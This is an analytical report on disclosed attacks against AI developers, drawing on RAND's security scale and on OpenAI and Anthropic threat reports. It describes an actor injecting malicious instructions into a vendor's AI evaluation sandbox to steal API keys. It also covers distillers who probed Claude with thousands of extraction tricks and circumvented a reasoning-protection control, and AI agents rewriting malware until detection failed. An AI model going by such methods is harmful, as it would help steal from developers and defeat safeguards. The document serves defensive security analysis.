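# What thwarted attacks disclosed by AI developers reveal about their defenses

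## What counts as a thwarted attack, and the terms needed

A thwarted attack is an attempt against an AI developer's people, systems or models that, by the developer's own account, did not reach its goal. Outsiders usually learn of such attempts from the developer. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped phishing emails that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had sent to its staff. How strongly such a disclosure indicates good security depends on what the attackers wanted, how far they got and how capable they were.

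### What a developer has to protect

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its day) has several things worth stealing, but most discussion concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US nonprofit research organization RAND, explains that stealing the weights spares a thief the training, which takes vast computing power, data and research skill. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer also can't monitor the stolen copy.

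Research secrets are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes them as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They exist in code, in documents and in researchers' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen training method can't be run, but a rival with enough chips and engineers can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

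Developers also hold credentials (passwords, login tokens, encryption keys) and customer data (whatever users and businesses have typed or uploaded). Attackers want credentials mainly because they give access to the developer's other assets.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the routes to the company's model weights into three phases: initial compromise, movement through the network, and finding and removing the target. Splitting the first and last phases in two gives five stages: approach, entry, spread, goal and removal of data. The attacker faces different controls, meaning individual protective measures, at each stage.

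A hypothetical attacker who wants a model's weights might start by emailing a researcher, posing as a conference organizer and attaching a "draft program" that contains malware. This is spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for a specific person to get them to run malware or give up credentials. An email filter may catch the message, or the researcher may become suspicious.

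If the employee opens the file, the attacker is at the point of entry. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its staff's devices, which should stop the cruder kinds of malware. If she had asked for his password instead, a hardware login key could have prevented her from logging in with the password alone.

If she gets in anyway, the researcher's laptop probably does not hold the weights, so she has to spread to other machines. She looks for stored passwords, badly configured servers and accounts with wider rights than his. To stop her, the developer relies on dividing its network into separate parts and giving each account only the rights its owner needs.

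To reach her goal, she needs access to the weights themselves. At Anthropic, an employee who wants that access must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. One hijacked account is therefore less likely to be enough.

The last step is to remove the stolen data, which is difficult for weights because the files are so large. RAND's researchers assume that a frontier model fills terabytes of storage. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and expects that copying them out will eventually take so long that somebody would notice. The limit does much less to protect research secrets, which can be only a few lines of text.

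If the filter catches the attacker's first email, the attack doesn't test any of the later controls. The login keys may be excellent, or half the staff may be exempt from using them, and the blocked email looks the same either way. Suppose an intrusion has to pass five independent controls in sequence, starting with the email filter. At company A, every control stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. Company B has the same filter, but each of its four inner controls stops only 10%. Out of 100,000 attempts, one gets all the way through at A and about 6,600 at B. Both companies stop 90,000 at the filter, and either could publish the same truthful account of any one of them.

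The filter also protects against only one route of attack, the compromise of employees' devices. Anthropic lists three other routes for an initial compromise: attacks through suppliers and outside software, physical attacks such as office break-ins, and attacks on cloud servers and services. A phishing email doesn't test the defenses against any of these. RAND's researchers, who list 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights), likewise say that strong security against one category does not protect an organization from the others.

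### Blocked, contained and disrupted

Companies say that they "stopped" an attack at very different points along this path, so the point needs a name.

An attack is *blocked* if it fails before entry. For example, a developer's mail system deletes a message with a malicious attachment before it reaches the researcher. The attacker learns at most that the address exists.

An attack is *contained* if the attacker gets in but fails to reach the goal. For example, suppose a contractor types her password into a fake login page. The attacker signs in as her, reads her calendar and part of an internal wiki, and loses the session forty minutes later, when a security analyst notices a login from a country the contractor has never visited.

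An attack is *disrupted* if the defenders end it after it has run for some time, by which point the attacker may have gained something. For example, an intruder might spend seven weeks on a server and copy a batch of planning documents before an engineer finds the malware. The weights are untouched, and the company announces that it has disrupted an espionage operation. Under the definition at the start of this section, that attack counts as thwarted only if the company also says the intruder wanted more than the documents.

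A contained attack is more embarrassing than a blocked one because the attacker got in, but it is also more informative because an inner control had to work. Whether an attack was contained or successful depends on the attacker's goal, which the developer usually has to guess. For example, if the person who read the wiki was looking for the information in it, that attack succeeded.

### Three kinds of incident in the same reports

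Developers' threat reports put attacks on the company beside two other kinds of incident.

One is the misuse of its models against other people. In OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the post that introduced the threat report of that October, the company wrote that since the start of the year it had disrupted more than 20 operations and networks that tried to use its models. The post is about hackers and propagandists as users of the company's products, whereas the phishing of OpenAI's own staff, which the full report covers as well, is about the company as a target. A count of banned accounts says something about how well OpenAI watches its users. It has almost no bearing on whether an intruder could reach OpenAI's weights. (Note too the word "disrupted", from which nobody can tell how much the operators had achieved before they lost their accounts.)

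A company could defend well against misuse but poorly against theft of its models' weights, and Anthropic's rules treat the two problems separately. Its deployment standard deals with misuse, and its measures include classifiers, which are models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Its security standard deals with theft of the weights and covers the login keys, network controls and approvals described above.

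The other kind is the distillation campaign, in which attackers query a model in bulk, often through fraudulent accounts, to train another model on its answers. This has features of both misuse and theft. RAND's 2024 report, which covers the mimicry of weights as well as their theft, lists distillation as an attack vector but does not address protection against other misuse of a model's public interface. The developer may lose something valuable, but the attackers use the same interface as paying customers and need never enter the company's internal network. A distillation campaign therefore tests how well the developer checks new accounts, limits the number of queries and spots suspicious patterns in them.

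Only attacks on the developer itself directly test its network. Some incidents can be mixed. A group might use a chatbot to help draft phishing emails and then send them to the chatbot's maker, or a distiller might steal an employee's login to get around the query limits. In these cases, only the phishing or the stolen login bears on the network, so it needs to be judged separately from the rest of the incident.

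### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

An email filter that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence service, so judging a thwarted attack requires a scale of attacker capability. The most widely used scale for AI developers comes from RAND's 2024 report. It grades attackers by *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5, and matches each class with a *security level*, from SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it.

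| Attacker class | Comparable operation | Who runs such operations | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
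| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations of this class |
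| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

RAND's classes apply to operations rather than organizations. A group capable of an OC4 operation may also do low-priority work, such as sending a batch of careless emails, which RAND's definition puts in OC2. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

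RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies. The experts estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. It placed email security tools at SL2, an insider threat program and two independent layers of security at SL3, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store at SL4. So a blocked phishing email is evidence about a control that RAND already expects of a developer guarding against a lone professional.

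The experts agreed far more about the weaker three classes than about OC4 and OC5, where much of the evidence is secret, so the top of the scale is less certain than the bottom. RAND's researchers also describe the lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so any rating is a matter of judgment. That includes the ratings from security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, a brief second-hand account from December 2026.

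RAND has added to the scale since 2024 without redefining it. A June 2024 revision changed only acknowledgments, formatting and an appendix. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and security levels with the same definitions, renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, and added a parallel series for research secrets, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer may sensibly aim for different levels on the two. In their example, a company pursues level four for its weights but stays at level two for its research secrets, so a company's security level is not always a single number. A month later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the third level into 262 specific controls against 31 attack vectors, still with organized crime and insiders as the opponents. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,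 2026) adopts the term for the top level and drafts a standard for it.

Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" comes from the company's own scale, though the shared number makes it easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Its security requirements cover criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, much as SL3 does. They exclude state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's OC3, by contrast, explicitly includes people as well placed as a senior member of the research team.

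Readers can use these terms to classify a reported attack by its kind, the stage at which it failed, and the class of operation behind it, as far as the developer has published the facts. The developer also chose which facts to publish and whether to publish at all, which raises the question of what an outsider can infer about a developer's defenses from its own report of a failed attack.

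## Establishing what was blocked: OpenAI's 2024 phishing report

To judge a report of a failed attack, an outsider first has to work out what the developer stopped and how the developer knows. Two first-hand accounts of the SweetSpecter emails are available. OpenAI's threat report *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) covers them in about four pages, among case studies of people misusing ChatGPT. *Security Brief*, published five months earlier by the email security company Proofpoint, describes the same campaign without naming the target. The two companies agree closely about the attack, but only OpenAI says whether it failed.

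### What the emails would have done

The attackers wrote from a free email account and posed as a ChatGPT user who had run into errors. According to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024), they asked the recipient to help with questions about the problem or pass them on to technical staff. The questions were supposedly in an attachment called "some problems.zip". The request to pass them on could have been the more dangerous one, since an engineer is more likely to open a file from a colleague than from a stranger.

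On a Windows computer, opening the contents of that attachment would have set off a chain of events, which Proofpoint describes in more detail than OpenAI:

1. The zip archive unpacks to a shortcut file. Windows shortcuts normally open a program or document, but they can also carry commands.
2. The shortcut starts a script, which displays a Word document listing ChatGPT error messages. The recipient sees roughly what the email promised.
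3. Behind the document, the script installs a software library that lets it call Windows functions directly. It uses them to decrypt and unpack a program hidden inside the script.
4. That program, SugarGh0st, is a remote access trojan, meaning malware that gives an outsider control of the machine. It logs keystrokes and checks in with the attackers' server, and they can use it to run commands, take screenshots and copy files out.

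On the corporate accounts, OpenAI reports, the attack ended before the first step, so it tested none of the company's later defenses.

Little in the attack chain was new. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, had described SugarGh0st in November 2023, after finding it aimed at targets including Uzbekistan's foreign ministry. Proofpoint found that the shortcut file was nearly identical to the ones Talos had described, down to the faked timestamps. One of the library files had circulated since February 2022. Proofpoint first saw the other files on 8 May 2024, so a filter that compared exact file fingerprints would have had little to match that day. A filter could instead have looked for the general pattern, which had been public for six months.

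### The number of targets, the dates and the name

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently with a direct connection to one leading American AI organization. The true number may be higher, because Proofpoint could count only the targets visible to its own systems. OpenAI says only that the email went to "a small number" of employees. When Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) covered the campaign that May, the organization was still unnamed. It can be identified as OpenAI because OpenAI's report reproduces the email with a credit to Proofpoint and gives the same month, malware and attachment name, which is enough to treat the two accounts as describing one campaign.

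The attack files date from 8 May, and Proofpoint published its findings on 16 May. OpenAI dates the tip that alerted it only to "May 2024", so the tip may have come before or after Proofpoint published. OpenAI announced its threat report on 9 October, and the press covered it that day. (OpenAI later put the case study on a separate web page, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), which is dated 1 October.) OpenAI does not explain the five-month gap, but investigating the group's ChatGPT accounts may have taken some of that time.

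The name is a bigger problem than the dates, because two security companies use it for different things. Proofpoint uses "UNK_SweetSpecter" for a cluster of activity that it has not observed enough to give a permanent number. *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, uses "SweetSpecter" for a piece of malware. The group using that malware had stolen email from governments and targeted at least seven governmental bodies. OpenAI's report links to both companies' work. It describes the attacker's earlier targets as political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which is Unit 42's description almost word for word. Proofpoint instead lists an American telecommunications company, an international media organization and a South Asian government body as earlier SugarGh0st targets.

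The same people may be behind the phishing emails OpenAI blocked and the theft of diplomats' email, but Proofpoint doesn't connect the two. Until someone does, OpenAI's filter shouldn't be credited with stopping the group that stole the diplomats' email.

### Reading OpenAI's wording

| What OpenAI states | What remains open |
|---|---|
| A "credible source" with its own security team reported the emails in May 2024 | Who the source was, and whether OpenAI had already noticed anything |
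| The group wrote to both corporate and personal accounts | How many emails went to each |
| Existing controls kept the emails out of corporate accounts | Which controls, and what they recognized |
| The attempts on personal accounts were also "unsuccessful" | Whether any arrived, and whether anyone opened one |
| The security team contacted the employees it believed to be targets | Whether it also looked for other recipients or searched computers for the malware |
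| It found and banned ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure | How long the group had been using them |
| No earlier public report had this actor targeting an American AI company | How many other attacks OpenAI faced that year, and how they ended |

OpenAI describes the outcome of the phishing six times. In the summary and at the start of the case study, it calls the attempts on personal and corporate addresses unsuccessful. Under the picture of the email, it says that its security systems blocked "these emails". It later refers to failed attempts to compromise employee accounts, and it ends the case study by saying that it blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes". OpenAI explains how it learned the outcome only in the remaining description. Its security team contacted the targeted employees and found that "existing security controls prevented the emails from ever reaching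 their corporate emails". This description is also the narrowest of the six, because it covers only corporate email. The claim at the end of the case study is broader than the investigation, as OpenAI describes it, supports.

The difference matters because OpenAI's mail filter doesn't cover its employees' private accounts. A private provider may have blocked the email, or the employee may have ignored it or opened it on a Mac, where Windows malware wouldn't run. In any of these cases, OpenAI could truthfully call the attack unsuccessful, but its email controls wouldn't be the reason it failed. Attackers can also reach the company through private mail, since some people read it on work laptops.

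Proofpoint's brief contains two hints that personal addresses were a real part of the campaign. Proofpoint used open-source research to tie the recipients to one organization, which it would hardly have needed if every address had ended in the company's name. Proofpoint also thanks a threat team at Yahoo, a large provider of personal email. This is guesswork. The first hint may only reflect discretion about a victim, and neither company gives a breakdown of personal and work addresses.

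Proofpoint published the address of the server that this version of SugarGh0st connected to and hashes of its files. OpenAI could have searched its network records for connections to that server and its laptops for those files. Finding neither would be good evidence that the malware never ran on a company machine, whichever account the email had come through. OpenAI may well have done this, but the only step it reports is contacting the employees.

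The outside tip bears on whether OpenAI could notice the campaign, which is a different ability from blocking it. Filters discard malicious mail constantly and nobody studies each message, so a company can block a campaign without recognizing it as one. OpenAI writes that it detected the actor following the tip, and doesn't claim that its staff had already spotted a pattern in the blocked mail. If the attackers had then switched to phone calls, a company would have had reason to warn the people targeted only if it had noticed the emails.

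OpenAI also never names the control that worked. It writes of "security controls", "security systems" and "security mechanisms", which could cover several different things. A rule that rejects any archive containing a shortcut file would stop more sophisticated malware sent in the same kind of archive, but not a link to a fake login page. A scanner that recognized SugarGh0st might catch it in other kinds of file but miss a newly written program. Neither company says whether OpenAI bought its mail filtering from Proofpoint; if it did, the block and the tip could have come from the same supplier.

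The case study omits other attempts. It includes no count of phishing campaigns against OpenAI, no success rate for the filter, and no mention of OpenAI's 2023 breach. OpenAI describes its case studies as a sample of the activity it disrupted. It could have published the same four pages whether the filter had stopped the year's only serious phishing campaign or had let through three of fifty.

### What can be said for OpenAI

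OpenAI's account deserves more credit than this list of gaps suggests. The word "existing" implies that the controls were already in place, so they would have protected employees' work accounts from these emails even without the tip. Security teams want filters that work without human attention, and it would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not investigating every message its filter rejected.

OpenAI responded sensibly to the tip. It talked to the targeted employees, which was the obvious way to find out about their personal accounts, and it may have based the word "unsuccessful" on their answers. The company then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. Some users were asking how to find systems still exposed to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, and others wanted help attacking a car manufacturer's systems. OpenAI banned the accounts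 and published a list of the requests, which Proofpoint could not have done from outside. The word "disrupted" in OpenAI's summary fits this part of the case best.

OpenAI also disclosed the tip and the personal accounts, which make the story less flattering. It could have left them out, and hardly anyone would have known. It gave the episode little prominence, listing it last of five points in the report's summary and omitting it from the post announcing the report. Proofpoint published a separate account before OpenAI had said anything, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI invented or exaggerated the attack itself.

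So the charitable reading is probably right about the corporate mailboxes, and the block there was real, but it was a small success. OpenAI described the emails as copies of one message with the same attachment. A rule that caught one would almost certainly have caught them all, so blocking nine tested the filter little more than blocking one would have. The malware belonged to a known family, and Proofpoint called the group's attack chains technically unsophisticated, although it considered the targeting extremely precise.

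### How the press retold it

Several news outlets claimed more than OpenAI had, most often that the group had used ChatGPT to attack OpenAI itself. ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks* says the group used OpenAI's tools to try to phish OpenAI's staff, and The Express Tribune's *Hackers misusing ChatGPT easier to detect* says it used ChatGPT to "research and execute" the campaign. OpenAI had written that the group was misusing its models while "simultaneously" phishing its employees, not that it used the models for the phishing. The closest requests OpenAI listed were a question about lures and attachment names for government employees and a request to reword a job advertisement, whereas the email to OpenAI's staff asked for technical support. OpenAI's later web page says that the group used AI to "support spear-phishing activity", but not that this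 activity targeted OpenAI's employees.

Some headlines also overstated the attacker's known ties to China. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", a tentative claim about its location. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees* and Firstpost's *OpenAI claims to have foiled China-backed election interference, phishing attacks* (2024) described the phishing as China-backed, which implies state sponsorship. Proofpoint, which had examined the malware, could not attribute the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Firstpost also described all of the more than 20 operations in OpenAI's report as attempts at election disinformation. But OpenAI had found election-related content in only four networks, and it linked none of those to China.

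Coverage of the defense was closer to the original but tended to omit the qualifications. Fiegerman's Bloomberg story, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024), quoted the key sentence about corporate email in full but left out the tip and the personal accounts, so readers could not tell that the word "corporate" excluded anything. The Washington Times (2024) reported the tip and both kinds of account, but concluded that OpenAI "did not fall victim" to the group, without limiting that claim to corporate email. Firstpost wrote that the security team had "quickly" reached the employees, though OpenAI gives no timing.

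SC Media's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers* is the best account. It mentions the tip and limits the finding to company accounts, but it credits OpenAI's "email security systems", a more specific control than any OpenAI named. At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* describes SweetSpecter as a phishing method built with ChatGPT and omits the attack on OpenAI's staff.

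These mistakes matter to anyone who counts news stories as confirmation. Fiegerman, SC Media, The Washington Times, ITPro and Firstpost all relied on OpenAI's report for the claim that the phishing failed, and none cited a second source, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond OpenAI's own statement.

OpenAI's own account of the campaign also changed. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), a March post about its security program, cites the campaign as an example of what the company does "when we identify threats targeting us". The post praises the company for sharing what it learns with other AI developers but omits the outside source whose tip started the investigation.

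## Judging how capable the attacker was and how far it got

OpenAI's success against SweetSpecter is stronger evidence of good security if the group was skilled. OpenAI did not rate the group on RAND's scale of attacker capability, so outsiders have to rate it from the published details.

### Placing an attacker on RAND's scale

RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, time and money. Outsiders can rarely see these, but they often learn something about the attackers' tools, effort, persistence and access. Tools that anyone can download suggest a lower class than a zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. Effort is the work put into this particular target, such as finding out who works there and on what. Attackers show persistence if they fail and come back by another route. Access is whatever they start with that an ordinary outsider lacks, such as a stolen login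 or an accomplice on the staff.

A single attempt shows only the minimum an attacker can do. Attackers have good reason to try a basic method first, because a defender who notices a zero-day can get the flaw fixed. If the basic method fails and they give up, the developer has stopped only a basic attack, however capable the attackers were. If they return with better tools and nobody notices, the developer's report of the first attempt will be accurate but very misleading.

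AI has made an attacker's tools a weaker clue to its capability than they were when RAND published its scale in 2024. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers a group that the company calls GTG-10007. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. They had Claude analyze the software of network appliances around the clock, and one of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case, a lone hacktivist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress and broke into at least four sites. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

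Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. Both findings are based on people Anthropic caught using Claude, so they may not hold for attackers in general.

RAND's scale still applies when AI agents do the work of people, because it compares operations, not the number of people running them. One person whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced professionals is running an OC3 operation, though far more people may now be able to run one.

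"State-linked" doesn't correspond to any class. It can describe an intelligence officer, a contractor or someone who hopes to become one. One of the GTG-10007 students, for example, was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. States also give their hackers routine work. The CyberScoop headline *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* has the same problem, since a "state-level" campaign could be anything from a junior officer's phishing to a multi-year operation with a thousand specialists.

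GTG-20006 is an example of a more serious state effort. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian espionage. The group pursued more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi to reach particular guests. When a security product recognized its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group also abused the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services, which doesn't require a malicious attachment, so a filter that stopped SweetSpecter's zip file might not have stopped GTG-20006.

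### Placing SweetSpecter

| Clue | What the published accounts show | Class it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A known trojan and an attack chain that Proofpoint called unsophisticated, with some newly built files | OC2 |
| Effort | One message to a few precisely chosen people | OC2, possibly OC3 |
| Persistence | No report of a second attempt | OC2 at most, if there was none |
| Access | A free email account and no sign of inside help | OC1 or OC2 |

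OC2 is the best estimate of the attacker's capability. One broadly capable professional could have adapted the malware, researched fewer than ten people and written the email within a few weeks, probably for $10,000 or less. OC1 seems too low for someone who had a working trojan and knew whom to send it to.

The case for rating the attacker OC3 rests on the earlier SugarGh0st targets that Proofpoint lists, since a group that runs several such campaigns may well have ten people and the budget to support them. But OpenAI faced only part of that group's effort.

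Much of the remaining uncertainty exists because the attack was blocked. The malware never ran on the corporate accounts, so nobody saw whether the attackers could have moved through OpenAI's network. They may have been experts at that stage despite being careless about email. OpenAI also doesn't say whether they tried again, and a later attempt, for example through a supplier, would raise the grade of the whole operation. A reasonable guess is 75% for OC2, 20% for OC3 and 5% for the other classes together, though no data exist to check those numbers.

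Proof that a Chinese agency had ordered the emails would hardly change the estimate, because it would show only that the senders could have used more resources, not that they did.

### GTG-50020 and the pre-release Claude model

Anthropic's September report also describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that wanted something from Anthropic itself. Before turning to AI companies, it broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

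The attack began with an AI vendor that Anthropic doesn't name. The vendor ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment set apart from its other systems. The actor fed malicious instructions into the sandbox and obtained the credentials stored there, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. The actor then switched its attack work to the stolen keys, so the vendor may have been paying for further attacks on itself.

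In a second campaign, the actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It repeated the path that had worked before, with small changes for each target. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. According to Anthropic, the actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of them failed, and it never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

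The attacker looks like OC3, the class that includes criminal syndicates, though toward the lower end. It had several automated systems, including one that created accounts with false identities and another that ran an open-source hacking platform without human supervision. It also had stolen keys and a clear goal that it pursued in many ways. But covering thirty companies in four days left little time for patient work on any of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were involved, and with this much automation it could have been one person.

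The actor got much further with the vendor than with Anthropic. The attack on the vendor succeeded, because the actor broke in and stole the keys. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other thirty companies the actor broke into. The attack on Anthropic itself was thwarted, but how much this shows about its defenses depends on what the dozen avenues were, and the company doesn't describe them.

If the actor had phished Anthropic's staff, probed its servers and logged in with the stolen account of a partner testing the new model, several of Anthropic's controls would have held against a determined criminal. But if every attempt had gone through vendors without access to the new model, the vendors' keys couldn't have given access to it, however weak Anthropic's network was. Anthropic would then deserve credit for limiting who could use the model, but the attack wouldn't have tested how well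 the company could resist a break-in.

The phrase "own systems" also excludes the other places where unreleased models sometimes run. After its models reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic set requirements that partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. A partner with weak security could therefore expose a model even if nobody breached Anthropic's network. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a related lapse, in which an access path to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, stayed open for several weeks, although nobody breached the company's core networks.

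Anthropic probably knows the actor's goal because the actor was using Claude, so its account is more informative about motive than OpenAI's account of SweetSpecter. But the stolen keys were for several providers, and Anthropic would have seen less of any work the actor did with other companies' models.

### Job applicants under false identities

An attacker who can't break into a developer can try to get hired there. Anthropic's amended S-1, which it filed with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing, says the company has been, and expects to keep being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which covers the first version of the filing, mentions such applicants only as a possibility. Anthropic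 may have strengthened the wording between versions, or CBS News may have softened it in paraphrase.

The quoted sentence doesn't describe a thwarted attack, because it doesn't state that the applicants failed. Anthropic must have recognized at least some of them to know about them, but it could have done so at any point. It may have blocked a fake résumé, contained an impostor in his first week or disrupted one who had been reading internal documents for a year. The sentence also doesn't specify how many applicants there were, who sent them or which jobs they wanted.

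Getting through the early stages of hiring no longer takes much skill. OpenAI found people using ChatGPT to produce large numbers of résumés tailored to job descriptions, and to answer coding assignments and live interview questions. Some appeared to be contractors who filled in applications for a core group and asked it about their pay. That is an organized business but not necessarily espionage, since some impostors only want the salary.

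An applicant's skill may also matter less than the job they get. RAND's OC3 category includes insiders with modest means but real access, so an ordinary fraudster could become an OC3 threat by getting a job close to the model weights.

Numbers would help, although they can mislead. Index.vn reports secondhand that Amazon has blocked more than 1,800 attempts to get IT jobs, and that the security company SentinelOne had linked about 360 fake identities to more than 1,000 applications, or nearly three per identity. A count of blocked applications can therefore be much larger than the number of impostors, and it leaves out those who were hired. Even so, a count from Anthropic, with the stage at which it caught each applicant, would be far more useful than the statement that such applicants exist.

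### What Anthropic disrupted when it stopped distillation

Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has identified and disrupted distillation campaigns by seven AI labs based in China. It gives exchange counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period given.

| Lab | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
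| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before its answer. They saved the results as training data. At the campaign's peak, they collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

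It is hard to see what Anthropic thwarted here, because the operators wanted Claude's answers and had been collecting them for months. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to distill Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also found in its own experiments that distillation brings significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If both statements are right, Alibaba had achieved much of its goal before Anthropic stopped it. Moonshot and DeepSeek benefited even sooner, because they forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed its answers off as their own.

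The bans may still have prevented much later collection, but Anthropic does not estimate how much. It also does not say how many of the "observed" exchanges gave the labs what they wanted. Some may have contained only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. This may make its eventual action more thorough, but collection can continue during the investigation.

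Some controls did better than the overall result suggests, and others did worse. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defenses rejected the vast majority, but a few tricks worked, and the lab used those for a larger campaign. Even a very high rejection rate offers little protection if the attacker can find the exceptions and repeat them. Another control had Claude return a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek bypassed it entirely by opening new sessions and having Claude convert the reference back.

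The most convincing defense was Anthropic's against Zhipu. Zhipu's researchers wanted to distill the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up on Fable after its safeguards spoiled their results. They continued the project with the leading model of another American developer, and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

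Anthropic has used "disrupted" for partly successful operations before. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack other organizations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's stock-market filing describes roughly 30 targets and a limited number of successful intrusions.

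Distillation fits poorly on RAND's scale. At an assumed one cent each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $1.5 million, which is above the OC3 ceiling. But an OC4 label would wrongly suggest that a very capable attacker had tested Anthropic's network. CyberScoop reports that in the same week, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation. Their accusation supports Anthropic's claim that the practice exists, but not its figures for each lab.

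Other developers face the same problem. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026. Still, all the detailed cases above concern OpenAI or Anthropic, so we can't tell from them whether Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Mistral is better or worse defended. A developer that publishes no such cases may have had fewer attacks, noticed fewer or kept quiet about them.

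### The attackers Anthropic claims to withstand

Readers can also compare a blocked attack with what the developer promised. In May 2025, Anthropic listed the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should keep away from its model weights. The list includes criminals, corporate spies, hacktivists, terrorist organizations, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes targeted state programs and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attack chains from zero-days.

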